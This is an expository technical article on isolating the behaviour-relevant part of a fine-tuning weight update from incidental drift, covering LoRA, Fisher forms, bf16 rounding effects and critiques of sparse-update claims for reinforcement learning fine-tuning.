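# Separating the behaviour-relevant part of a weight update from incidental optimizer drift

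## What a weight update is and why its relevant part is hard to identify

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that already works, usually to give it a new skill or manner. Training changes the network's weights, the numbers that turn its inputs into outputs. The weight update, or delta (Δ), is the weights after a training stage minus the weights before it, entry by entry. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) calls this difference a task vector. The model before that stage is the base model, even if it had already been fine-tuned. Adding the whole delta to the base model's weights gives back the fine-tuned model exactly.

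The behaviour-relevant part of the delta is the part that produces the change in behaviour an investigator cares about, such as correct arithmetic or a politer tone. It is defined only relative to a stated measure of behaviour on stated inputs. The rest is incidental drift, which the behaviour does not need. Subtracting the original weights from the trained weights gives only the sum of the two parts. Separating them is hard because very different deltas can produce the same behaviour, and a single training run yields only one of them.

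### How training produces a delta

A language model is first pretrained to predict a large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the next stage, post-training, into three kinds of optimization. One of these, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on prompts paired with finished answers. It raises the probability of those answers by minimizing −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y after prompt x.

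Preference fine-tuning works from judgements about which answers people like better. Its best-known simple form is direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l and minimizes

−log σ( β [ log π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

Here π_ref is a frozen reference model (normally the model at the start of the stage), σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, each measured against the reference.

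In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model trains on answers it writes itself. A program checks each answer (for example, the final number of a sum), and training minimizes −A(x,y) log π(y|x). The advantage A is positive if the answer scored better than the others to the same prompt and negative if it scored worse.

Training stages move the weights by very different amounts. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured released checkpoints and found that SFT stages moved the weights by about 15% of their overall length, DPO stages by roughly 0.01% to 0.1%, and a long window of pretraining by more than a third. Yet the DPO models behave quite differently from their predecessors, so the size of an update is a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour.

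All of these methods can change every weight, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the change. It freezes each weight matrix and trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows. The delta is their product, Δ = BA, usually times a fixed constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, the factors hold about 131,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million. In the usual set-up, A starts at random values and B at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model. The factors are not unique because, as *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) points out, BA = (BC)(C⁻¹A) for any invertible matrix C. Two runs can therefore have quite different factors and the same delta, so comparisons should use the product.

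### A model with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and outputs a·x₁ + b·x₂. Both weights start at 0, so the base model outputs 0 for every input. We fine-tune it to output x, and every training input has x₁ = x₂ = x. The fine-tuned model outputs (a + b)x on these inputs, so training succeeds whenever a + b = 1. The weight updates (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) all meet this condition.

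| Delta | Split | Squared length | Inert share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 50% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) + (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0% |
| (3, −2) | (0.5, 0.5) + (2.5, −2.5) | 13 | 96% |

Each delta is (0.5, 0.5) plus a pair of the form (t, −t). The pair has no effect on these inputs because its contributions through the two weights cancel. Since t can be any number, infinitely many deltas give this one behaviour. Someone who receives only the delta (3, −2) cannot tell from its entries that almost all of it is superfluous. Splitting the delta this way requires knowing the inputs, and the split holds only for them. On an input with x₁ ≠ x₂, any nonzero pair would change the output.

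Even when the inputs are known, the delta can be split in more than one way. The delta (1, 0) also equals (0, 1) + (1, −1), and (0, 1) produces the behaviour just as well as (0.5, 0.5) does. The training data fix only the sum a + b, and (0.5, 0.5) stands out only because it is the shortest delta with the right sum. Strictly speaking, the relevant part is therefore a family of deltas that differ by inert pieces. Any method that returns one answer picks a member of this family by some convention, such as the shortest delta or the one with the fewest non-zero entries, so two methods can select different weights and still both return deltas that produce the behaviour.

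### Singular values and the Fisher form

The delta of a real network is a collection of matrices. The standard way to break down a matrix is the singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple pieces, s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …. Each piece takes the component of the input along a direction v, scales it by the singular value s, and outputs the result along a direction u. The singular values are ordered from largest to smallest, and their squares add up to the squared size of the matrix. A LoRA delta with r = 16 has at most 16 nonzero singular values. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) describes the deltas of full fine-tuning as having a few large singular values above a broad mass of small ones, called the spectral bulk. A large singular value indicates a large change to the weights, but not whether that change matters for behaviour. For example, the toy delta (3, −2),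 treated as a 1 × 2 matrix, has a single singular value of √13, or about 3.6. That is the largest of the three toy deltas, even though (3, −2) is the most wasteful of them.

The Fisher form measures effect on outputs instead. Suppose a small delta moves a language model's weights. At each position in some text, the scores that the model gives to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) shift a little. If every score rises by the same amount, the probabilities stay where they were, so what matters is how unevenly the scores shift, with likely tokens counting for more. The variance of the shifts under the base model's own probabilities captures this. Averaged over the text, that variance is the Fisher form ΔᵀFΔ, where F, the Fisher information matrix, has one row and one column for every weight. Half of it approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and the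 old predictions, a standard distance-like measure that is zero when two distributions agree:

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

F is far too large to store for a language model, but Shiromani calculates the Fisher form ΔᵀFΔ for a given delta without building the matrix, using one differentiation pass that computes the score shifts directly. In the two-weight model, if the output is the centre of a bell curve of variance 1, ΔᵀFΔ equals (a + b)² times the average of x². All three deltas therefore have the same Fisher form, though their squared lengths differ by up to a factor of 26, and the pair (t, −t) has a Fisher form of zero.

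The approximation holds for small deltas. Shiromani compared it with the actual divergence for six released deltas, and for the two that moved furthest, the actual divergence was 1.2 to 2.1 times the approximation. A Fisher form of zero can also be misleading. If the toy output is changed to a·b·x and the base weights stay at (0, 0), every direction has a Fisher form of zero because no infinitesimal step changes the output, yet the delta (1, 1) changes the output from 0 to x. A more practical limitation is that the form registers any change in prediction on the text used for the average, so a delta can have a large Fisher form because it changes the model's punctuation.

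### Where the drift comes from

Each training step estimates the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, from a small random sample of the data called a mini-batch. *GAC* (2026), a paper on mixing SFT with reinforcement learning, writes such an estimate as the noise-free gradient plus noise that averages to zero. With weight decay, a steady pull of all weights toward zero, a step of plain gradient descent is

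θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ( g(θₖ) + εₖ + λθₖ ),

where θₖ stands for the weights at step k, η for the learning rate, g for the noise-free gradient, εₖ for the noise and λ for the strength of the decay. Summing over all steps gives the delta as three totals, one for each term in the bracket. It would be convenient if the total of the g terms were the relevant part. It isn't, because the noise at one step changes the point at which the next gradient applies. Along directions that the loss constrains strongly, later gradients cancel earlier noise, so part of the gradient total is only a repair of the noise total. Along weakly constrained directions the gradients hardly push back, and independent errors pile up like a random walk, with a typical distance that grows as the square root of the number of steps.

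In the two-weight model, mini-batch noise does not change the final weights. The gradient for every example is a multiple of (1, 1), so the gradient for every mini-batch is too, and plain gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5) whatever the order of the data. Reaching (3, −2) requires some other source of variation. *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications* (2026) lists the common sources besides data order: initialization, the starting state of the optimizer, dropout masks (which switch off random units during training) and hardware that does not repeat its arithmetic exactly. If a dropout mask blanks x₂ for one step, that step changes only a. In a deep network, the gradients change direction as the weights move, so the order of the data also affects the final weights.

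LoRA provides the clearest mechanism. Suppose the toy model has a LoRA delta BA, where B is a single number and A is a random row of two numbers that barely changes during training. Training then adjusts B until the two entries of the delta add up to 1. The delta ends up as (3, −2) if that was the random draw for A, and as (1, 0) if the draw was (1, 0). The random draw therefore determines the delta's direction, and the data determine only its scale.

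Weight decay produces drift without any randomness. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) trained this same two-weight model on one example, x₁ = x₂ = 1 with target 2, starting from the weights (−1, 1). After about ten steps the weights were near (0, 2) and the loss was near zero. Over the next few hundred steps they slid along the line a + b = 2 to about (1, 1), the point on that line with the smallest norm. The first phase changed the weights by (1, 1), which was all the training example required. The second changed them by (1, −1), which has no effect on the output for that example but does affect other inputs, and the model could add two different numbers only after this change. Musat proves that, for vanishingly small learning rates and decay, once training reaches zero loss, the weights move in the direction that shrinks them fastest while keeping the loss at zero. Fine-tuning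 of language models is short and seldom reaches zero loss, so the theorem indicates the likely direction of the drift but not its size.

Abro and Tahir adopt this picture as a working assumption. They write the delta as Δ_signal + Δ_noise, where Δ_signal is structured and has few directions, and Δ_noise consists of independent random entries that accumulate over thousands of mini-batches and that the loss does not remove. The toy model gives some reason for caution, because mini-batch noise is a difference between gradients and so lies in the directions that the data already excite. Its spread may become nearly even over very long training, but need not do so in a brief fine-tune.

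### Three kinds of drift that need not coincide

Weight change that a behaviour does not need may be inert, meaning that removing it leaves the tested outputs unchanged. It may be seed-specific, meaning that another run of the same recipe with a different random seed (the number that sets the initialization and the data order) would have produced a different change in its place. Or it may be a side effect, which changes behaviour other than the one under study. These are different properties, so weight change that varies between runs is not necessarily safe to delete.

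Inert drift is not always seed-specific. Musat's slide moves every run from the base weights (−1, 1) by the same (1, −1), so a comparison of ten runs would show it as perfectly reproducible.

The opposite case, in which different deltas have the same effect, matters more because it defeats the natural method of keeping only the entries common to both runs. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on mathematics with LoRA, using the same loss under two seeds. The cosine between the two deltas (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. Yet the loss stayed nearly flat along the straight line between them, rising by just 0.004 at the midpoint. The deltas differed mainly in their input directions, since the leading output singular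 directions agreed at 0.99 and the leading input singular directions at 0.07. The same thing happens in the toy model. The deltas (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet both produce output x, and so does their midpoint. They share no non-zero entry, so keeping only the common entries would keep nothing.

A flat loss between two solutions is somewhat indirect evidence that they compute the same thing. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared the functions directly. Its models predict brain-scan responses to films from the internal features of a multimodal language model, which LoRA adapts to the task. Across 15 seeds, the weight updates had a mean cosine of 0.026. The changes they caused in the network's internal features agreed at 0.355 after one layer and at 0.860 by the layer that feeds the prediction, and the changes in the predictions correlated at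 0.934. The paper attributes the near-perpendicular updates to LoRA's randomly initialized matrix A, which changes little during training. Inspecting one matrix at a time would have missed the agreement, because the output changes of a single module agreed at only 0.151.

These results also undercut a plausible test based on size, because a delta that is small relative to the difference between two seeds of one recipe is not necessarily mostly noise. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of model merging, reports that the ratio of these two sizes is 1.0 to 1.1 for the weight changes specific to its specialist models, and correctly treats a ratio near 1 as a sign that size alone cannot separate the change from training noise. But if two seeds produce perpendicular deltas of equal length, the difference between them is √2 times that length, so the ratio is about 0.7 however well each delta works.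 The ratio for the brain-encoding deltas is almost exactly this value.

Part of an update can have side effects whether or not it has either of the other two properties. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) gave a network a handwritten digit and counted any digit of the same parity as correct, so many different output distributions could score perfectly. They first trained the network on this task together with clothing recognition, then fine-tuned it on parity alone. Supervised training on one arbitrary set of valid labels reduced clothing recognition more than reinforcement learning did at similar parity accuracy, and a different arbitrary set gave a different trade-off between the two tasks. Answering with the right parity requires neither set of labels, but a new seed would presumably not remove the damage, because the arbitrary choice is in the data. Forgetting closely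 followed the KL divergence from the base model on the new task (R² = 0.96), though the relationship was looser in language models (0.71).

Side effects are not always harmful, either. Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two language models on seven tasks each and tested each resulting model on nine unrelated benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three percentage points, 55 rose by at least three, and 41 changed by less than three.

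### What the separation is for

Which kind of drift matters depends on what the delta is used for. For explaining what a training stage did to a model, the main problem is seed-specific drift. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, mapped which internal features of a 1.7-billion-parameter model are active together, before and after a short LoRA fine-tune. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, the fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base. Two fine-tuned models that differed only in their seed were 0.034 to 0.038 from each other, more than half as far. An explanation based on a single run would therefore attribute to the training recipe details that a run with another seed would not reproduce. The same risk applies to the convention, used in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2026) and widely elsewhere,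 of calling the whole difference in weights the change that SFT induced. That description is true of one run, but it doesn't identify which part of the change the behaviour needed.

Repair instead aims to remove the side effects and keep the new skill, whether or not the harmful part would recur under another seed. The 55 improved scores complicate this, because moving the weights back toward their base values undoes the gains along with the damage.

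Other people want to combine deltas or store them in less space. Ilharco and colleagues found that adding the deltas of two image-classification tasks to one base model kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate models, while adding all eight of their tasks kept 91.2%. They also subtracted deltas to make a model lose a skill. In their largest image model, this cut average accuracy on the unwanted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, and accuracy on a control task from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random change matched to the delta's size in each layer also lowered control accuracy to 72.9%, but lowered accuracy on the unwanted tasks only to 60.9%. The loss on the control task may therefore come only from how far the weights moved, whatever the direction. If so, subtracting a shorter delta that still carried the skill would reduce control accuracy less. Compression also benefits from discarding weight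 changes that don't affect behaviour, but a compressed copy meant to match the fine-tuned model faithfully has to keep the side effects that a repair would remove.

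## Checking that the measured update is real

Subtracting one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) from another always gives a delta, even if the two models are unrelated or rounding has erased most of the changes made by training. Before looking for the behaviour-relevant part of a delta, an investigator should confirm that the second model descends from the first, find out which number formats the training run and the saved files used, and count how many of the delta's entries are exactly zero. These checks don't require running the model.

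### Lineage

The simplest lineage check is the cosine between the two full sets of weights. Fine-tuning moves the weights a short distance, so the cosine should be close to 1. If the delta is a tenth as long as the base weights and roughly perpendicular to them, the cosine is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. Two models that started from different random weights have a cosine of about 0.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, ran this check on released models of up to 8 billion parameters. The cosine was at least 0.99 for seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, but only 0.20 to 0.60 for mathematics and coding specialists, which had been trained on far more data. The SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, failed the check against the main release of its supposed base model, with a cosine of 0.00 across all 112 matrices.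 Altaf instead used as the base a checkpoint the institute had published from late in pretraining, which had a cosine of 0.995 with the SFT model. The model's documentation does not explain the mismatch, and Altaf had not confirmed the cause with the maintainers.

Singular values alone would not have exposed the error, because the difference between the two unrelated models was about as concentrated as the real SFT update. Altaf measured concentration by stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm of a matrix divided by the square of its largest singular value. As a fraction of its maximum, stable rank was 0.077 for the unrelated pair, 0.080 for the real SFT update and 0.336 for random matrices.

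A high cosine doesn't prove that a checkpoint is the parent either, because sibling checkpoints can also have high cosines. Two other late-pretraining runs of the same model had cosines of up to 0.991 with the SFT checkpoint. If all these sets of weights have about the same length, a cosine of 0.991 means a difference about a third longer than a cosine of 0.995 does. Subtracting a sibling instead of the parent would give a delta that is partly the difference between two pretraining runs. It is therefore best to identify the parent from the developer's record and use the cosine to check it.

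### Rounding during training

Developers train and release most language models in bf16, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the spacing doubles at every power of two. Between 1/64 and 1/32, neighbouring values are 1/8192 apart, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The bf16 value closest to 0.02 is 0.0200195, and the next one up is 0.0201416. An update has to be larger than half that gap, about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, to move a weight from the first value to the second.

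Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so each step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the scale of the gradient. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is common for DPO, a step takes the weight from 0.0200195 to 0.0200200. That change is about 120 times too small to cross half the gap to the next bf16 value, so the weight rounds back to 0.0200195. If the training program keeps the weights only in bf16, this happens at every step, and the weight never moves even if every gradient pushes it in the same direction.

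The standard remedy is to keep fp32 master weights, a 32-bit copy that the optimizer updates. Near 0.02, fp32 values are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so small steps still change the weight. Each pass through the network uses a fresh bf16 copy of the master weights, and after about 120 steps in one direction, a weight's bf16 value changes too.

Half the gap between adjacent bf16 values is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's size, so without master weights, a weight stops changing once it is larger than about 256 to 512 times the learning rate. Shiromani tested this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B for 600 steps of SFT or DPO with bf16 weights only.

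| Learning rate | Size above which weights freeze | Share of weights that never moved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00013 to 0.00026 | 99% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0013 to 0.0026 | 90–91% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.013 to 0.026 | 36–46% |

With master weights, the same recipes moved the model 1.5 to 14 times further at the two lower rates. Rounding also changed the direction of the delta, because only small weights could move. At equal distances, it cut the leverage (the delta's Fisher form relative to that of random changes of the same size) by a factor of 1.8 to 7.3. It is easy to train without master weights by mistake. Shiromani points out that loading a model in bf16 and then switching on a trainer's "mixed precision" option creates no master copy, although the option's name suggests that it does.

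Altaf made the mistake in a first round of experiments, in which 77% to 98% of the weights never changed, and discarded the results as a rounding artefact. After Altaf switched to fp32 weights, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same. An investigator who trains a model should therefore expect almost no exact zeros in the fp32 delta and suspect the set-up if there are many.

### Rounding in storage

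A run with master weights can still produce a published delta with many zeros, because developers usually round the final weights to bf16 for release. Shiromani separated the effect of this rounding from that of training without master weights by repeating the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B twice from its released SFT checkpoint, with the published recipe and fp32 master weights. After rounding to bf16, 47.8% of the weights in one repeat and 47.9% in the other were identical to the starting point. The released DPO model also shares 47.9% of its weights with the starting point, so rounding for release is enough to explain its zeros. This rounding also distorts the delta much less than training without master weights does, since it changed the leverage of the finished repeats by only 3%.

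Such a share is unsurprising given how far the weights moved. That DPO stage moved them by 0.085% of their overall norm, while a weight that starts on a bf16 value has to move by 0.2% to 0.4% of its own size before its stored value changes. An SFT stage that moves the weights by 10% or more is far above this threshold. Even if both stages moved every weight, we would expect many zeros in the measured DPO update and few in the SFT update.

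Rounding adds errors to the entries that do change. A weight that barely crosses a boundary appears to move by the whole gap, up to twice its true movement. To find out how much of a delta these errors could explain, Altaf simulated them by adding an independent random error of up to half a gap to every weight of both checkpoints. The largest singular value of the resulting error matrix is a rounding floor, because rounding errors of that size cannot by themselves create a stronger direction. For most released pairs, 91% to 100% of the delta's singular values were above the floor, compared with 13% for the OLMo 2 DPO stage and 3% for the reinforcement learning stage that followed.

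These two figures are probably too pessimistic because the simulation treats the two checkpoints' rounding errors as independent. When a weight barely moves, both checkpoints round it the same way and the errors cancel. In the attention and feed-forward matrices, which Altaf examined, 39% of entries in the DPO delta and 52% in the reinforcement learning delta are exactly zero. Weak directions in these deltas may still be real, but someone who has only the bf16 files cannot tell them from rounding error.

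The count of zeros is meaningful only if both files use the same format. Altaf's substitute base for OLMo 2 is in fp32, so it keeps digits that a bf16 file lacks. If one file is in fp32 and the other in bf16, nearly every entry of the difference will be non-zero, including entries for weights that training never changed. Converting both files to bf16 before subtracting avoids this.

### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

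These details bear on a widely cited claim by Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, that reinforcement learning changes only 5% to 30% of a model's weights. They compared public checkpoints from before and after training with seven algorithms, counting DPO as reinforcement learning. They treated two bf16 weights as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. By this measure, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over the layers.

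The 10⁻⁵ tolerance inflates the unchanged share. Below about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 values are less than 10⁻⁵ apart, so a small weight can move by one or more stored values and still count as unchanged. Rounding is also least likely to cancel updates to small weights. An appendix to the paper repeats the count with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. The unchanged share falls from 96% to 72% for one model and from 81% to 52% for another, but stays at 68% for a third. Across the twelve models in that appendix, 50% to 88% of weights are unchanged under the stricter tolerance.

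Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with one proportional to the weight, which for bf16 files amounts to checking whether the stored bits are identical. In the newer models they examined, RLVR left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 19%. With this better count, RLVR still changes a smaller share of the weights than SFT, although the typical RLVR update is less sparse than originally claimed.

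Mukherjee and colleagues assumed that unchanged weights had received no updates. From 21 saved checkpoints of one run, they estimated that this was true of 72% of the weights, and that another 8% received updates that cancelled out. But comparing bf16 checkpoints misses any update too small to change the stored value. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured the gradients directly. They trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics with a common RLVR algorithm, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same. Most weights in these models are larger than 0.01 in magnitude, but a single step is expected to change the stored value only for weights smaller than about 0.0008. From the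 sizes of the weights alone, they predicted that 95% to 98% of single-step updates would leave the stored value unchanged. They also cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the sparsity disappears when training uses fp32 throughout.

This account is convincing for single steps. Over a whole training stage, however, small steps add up in the master weights, so Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding cannot be the only cause. At their learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight of 0.02 needs only about 60 steps in a consistent direction before its bf16 value changes. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86% of the weights in DeepSeek-R1-Zero were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. If its training kept master weights, the steps for most of the unchanged weights must have largely cancelled out or become very small.

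That can happen without a special mechanism protecting those weights. If the steps pointed up and down at random, the weight would drift like the random walk described earlier, and it would take about 3,600 steps to move as far as 60 consistent ones. Adam's steps are also often smaller than the learning rate when gradients are noisy, so even more steps would be needed. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since gradients for many weights have no persistent direction, which keeps the net movement small, and rounding then turns small movements into exact zeros.

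Mukherjee and colleagues propose that the main cause is instead training on text close to what the model already writes. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, whereas DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting behaviour hardly mattered (68.8% unchanged without it, 69.8% with it). Familiar text could well reduce the net movement. But some of these comparisons use public checkpoints with incomplete training records, so differences in learning rate may explain part of the effect. Zhu and colleagues found that just raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity.

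The original paper also reports that the sparse updates have nearly full rank, at 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. However, scattered non-zero entries almost always produce full rank. A diagonal matrix with only one non-zero entry in each row, for example, has full rank. Random rounding errors would produce about as high a rank, so the rank gives no reason to think that the behaviour uses all the directions in the update.

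A retraining experiment in the same paper provides better evidence. Mukherjee and colleagues froze the weights that had not changed and repeated the training on the same data. With DPO, the average score on a set of reasoning tests was 41.9, compared with 40.3 for ordinary training. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, accuracy on mathematics was 72.2%, compared with 69.8%. Training only the changed weights was therefore enough to learn the task. Determining whether those weights are special would require a comparison with random subsets of the same size.

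The paper also emphasizes that the retrained models had nearly the same weights as the originals, matching on 94.0% of them for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. The frozen weights match by construction, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. In the released DPO and PRIME models, 81% and 77% of the weights are unchanged. If the shares were similar in this experiment, only about two-thirds of the trainable weights matched under DPO, and about three-fifths under PRIME.

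### Where the updates land

Different runs from the same base model tend to change the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice with different seeds, and each run changed 36.7% of the weights. Of the weights that changed in one run, 60.5% also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. The overlap stayed well above chance when they compared two runs that differed in seed, data and algorithm. One run changed 59.1% of the weights that the other changed (23.0% expected by chance), and the other changed 33.2% of the weights that the first changed (12.9% expected by chance).

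Zhu and colleagues compared five public RLVR runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and training recipes. For pairs of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in either. In the network's 13th block, this ratio averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected if the runs had changed weights independently. The changed weights also formed stripes along certain rows and columns.

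Their explanation is that each reinforcement learning step can change the model's outputs only slightly, so the structure of the pretrained network steers the step into directions that have little effect on the outputs. Rounding then hides the smallest changes. As a stand-in for the sensitive directions, they used "principal weights", the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of a weight matrix. Visible updates fell on principal weights less often than chance and on small weights more often than chance. In a causal test, they rotated parts of two attention layers before training, which changed the weights but not the function the network computed. The overlap with an unaltered run dropped to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the others.

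I would expect rounding alone to produce much of this pattern, however.

Every run starts from the same weights, and the small ones cross a rounding boundary most easily, whatever the data. Principal weights tend to be large, so their changes are the most likely to vanish. Rotating a layer changes which of its entries are small, so the overlap between runs should disappear there whether rounding or the network's structure causes it. Both papers' chance baselines treat all weights as equally likely to change. A better baseline would compare only weights of similar starting size, and any overlap beyond that would be evidence that the network's structure steers the updates.

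Zhu and colleagues also trained one model with only half of its weights free to change. After 320 steps, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 53.8% with only the principal half free, 55.4% with only the other half free, and 57.4% with all weights free. The choice of weights can therefore matter for learning, but the experiment has the same weakness, because changes to large weights take longer to reach the bf16 copy that the network uses.

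Agreement on which weights changed is also a weaker finding than agreement on how they changed. Two runs can change the same weight in opposite directions, so their deltas can be nearly perpendicular even when the sets of changed weights overlap heavily.

### What an unchanged weight says about relevance

If an entry in the delta between two stored models is exactly zero, the fine-tuned model still has the base value for that weight, so none of its behaviour requires a change there. This holds for every possible input, which testing on a sample of inputs cannot establish. Exact zeros therefore narrow the search to the non-zero entries, but those still mix the relevant part of the update with drift. A non-zero entry is not evidence of relevance, since a weight may have changed in storage merely because it was small.

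The behaviour may depend heavily on the base value of a weight whose delta is zero, and setting that weight to zero could destroy the skill. Training may also have moved the weight's fp32 master copy without crossing a rounding boundary. Another run may well change the same weight. In the two DPO runs that differed only in their seed, about 40% of the weights that changed in one were unchanged in the other. In the two-weight model, the zero in the delta (1, 0) shows that this solution does not need a change in b, although changing b alone could have produced the whole behaviour, as it does in (0, 1).

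## Choosing the behaviour and the inputs on which to test it

A delta entry that is exactly zero needs no further testing. To test the other entries, an investigator has to change the weights and see what happens to the behaviour. The result depends on how they measure the behaviour, which inputs they use, which model they compare against and how strict the test is, so the same part of a delta can be relevant under some choices but not others.

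### A definition of relevance

Let θ₀ be the base weights, Δ the delta and S the part of it under test. The investigator chooses a reference model R, a set of inputs D, a tolerance ε, and a measure d(θ, R; D) of how much a model with weights θ differs from R on those inputs. Then

S is sufficient if d(θ₀ + S, R; D) ≤ ε,

S is necessary if d(θ₀ + Δ − S, R; D) > ε.

R is usually the fine-tuned model. If the behaviour is a score such as accuracy, d is the difference between the two models' scores. S is behaviour-relevant if it is necessary in this sense, so its relevance also depends on d, D, ε and R. Sufficiency needs its own test because a delta can contain two parts that each produce the behaviour alone. Removing either part leaves the other in place, so neither counts as necessary.

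If the goal is to undo damage from fine-tuning, the repair should be measured against the base model rather than the fine-tuned one. Abro and Tahir therefore used two references when evaluating repaired models. On benchmarks that fine-tuning had damaged, they measured how much of the lost accuracy the repaired model regained, so 100% meant matching the base model. On benchmarks that fine-tuning had improved, they measured how much of the gain the repaired model kept, so 100% meant matching the fine-tuned model. Deleting the whole delta would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

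The tolerance should be larger than the measurement noise. For example, Abro and Tahir's threshold of three percentage points is about three times the score drift they measured in their evaluation set-up.

### The two-weight model on unequal inputs

In the two-weight model, every training input had x₁ = x₂, and the deltas (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) gave identical outputs. Each delta was (0.5, 0.5) plus a pair (t, −t) that had no effect on those inputs. On the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the output is the first weight, 0.5 + t.

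| Delta | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) | Contribution of (t, −t) at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (3, −2) | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |

The formerly inert pair now accounts for all the differences between the three models. The Fisher forms, which were equal on the training inputs, are now 1, 0.25 and 9.

Whether the pair in (3, −2) is useful depends on what we measure. Removing it changes the output at (1, 0) from 3 to 0.5, so a faithful copy of the fine-tuned model must keep it. But if the right answer at (1, 0) is 1, removing the pair cuts the error from 2 to 0.5. We can't determine the right answer from the training data, because they contain no such input.

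Most real test sets mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a fraction q of the inputs are (1, 0) and the rest are (1, 1). Removing the pair changes the output by t on (1, 0) and leaves it unchanged on (1, 1), so the mean squared change is qt². With a tolerance of 0.01, the pair (2.5, −2.5) counts as relevant only if more than 1 in 625 inputs is (1, 0). For the smaller pair (0.5, −0.5), the threshold is 1 in 25. If only 1 in 1,000 inputs is (1, 0), neither pair counts as relevant, even though removing the larger one changes the output on that input from 3 to 0.5.

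### Choosing a measure

For a language model, the usual measures are accuracy on a task, the loss (the negative log probability of the correct answer), the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, and the output of a classifier that labels whether each response shows the behaviour. These measures give conflicting results even on questions with only two possible answers. In the table below, the first column gives the probability of the correct answer before and after removing part of a delta.

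| Probability of the correct answer | Change in accuracy | Change in loss | KL from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 0.6 | 0 | +0.41 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 → 0.99 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 → 0.4 on one question, 0.4 → 0.6 on another | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

All three removed parts are irrelevant if judged by accuracy, but all three matter if judged by KL. If judged by loss, the first was useful, the second was harmful and the third had no effect. KL suits someone who wants a faithful copy of the fine-tuned model, but someone who cares only about a skill and uses KL would keep weight changes that are unrelated to that skill or make it worse.

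In the last row, both answers changed and the score stayed the same. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed models, proposes counting such cases directly. It defines flips as the share of answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse. This measure takes as little computation as accuracy, but it leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another.

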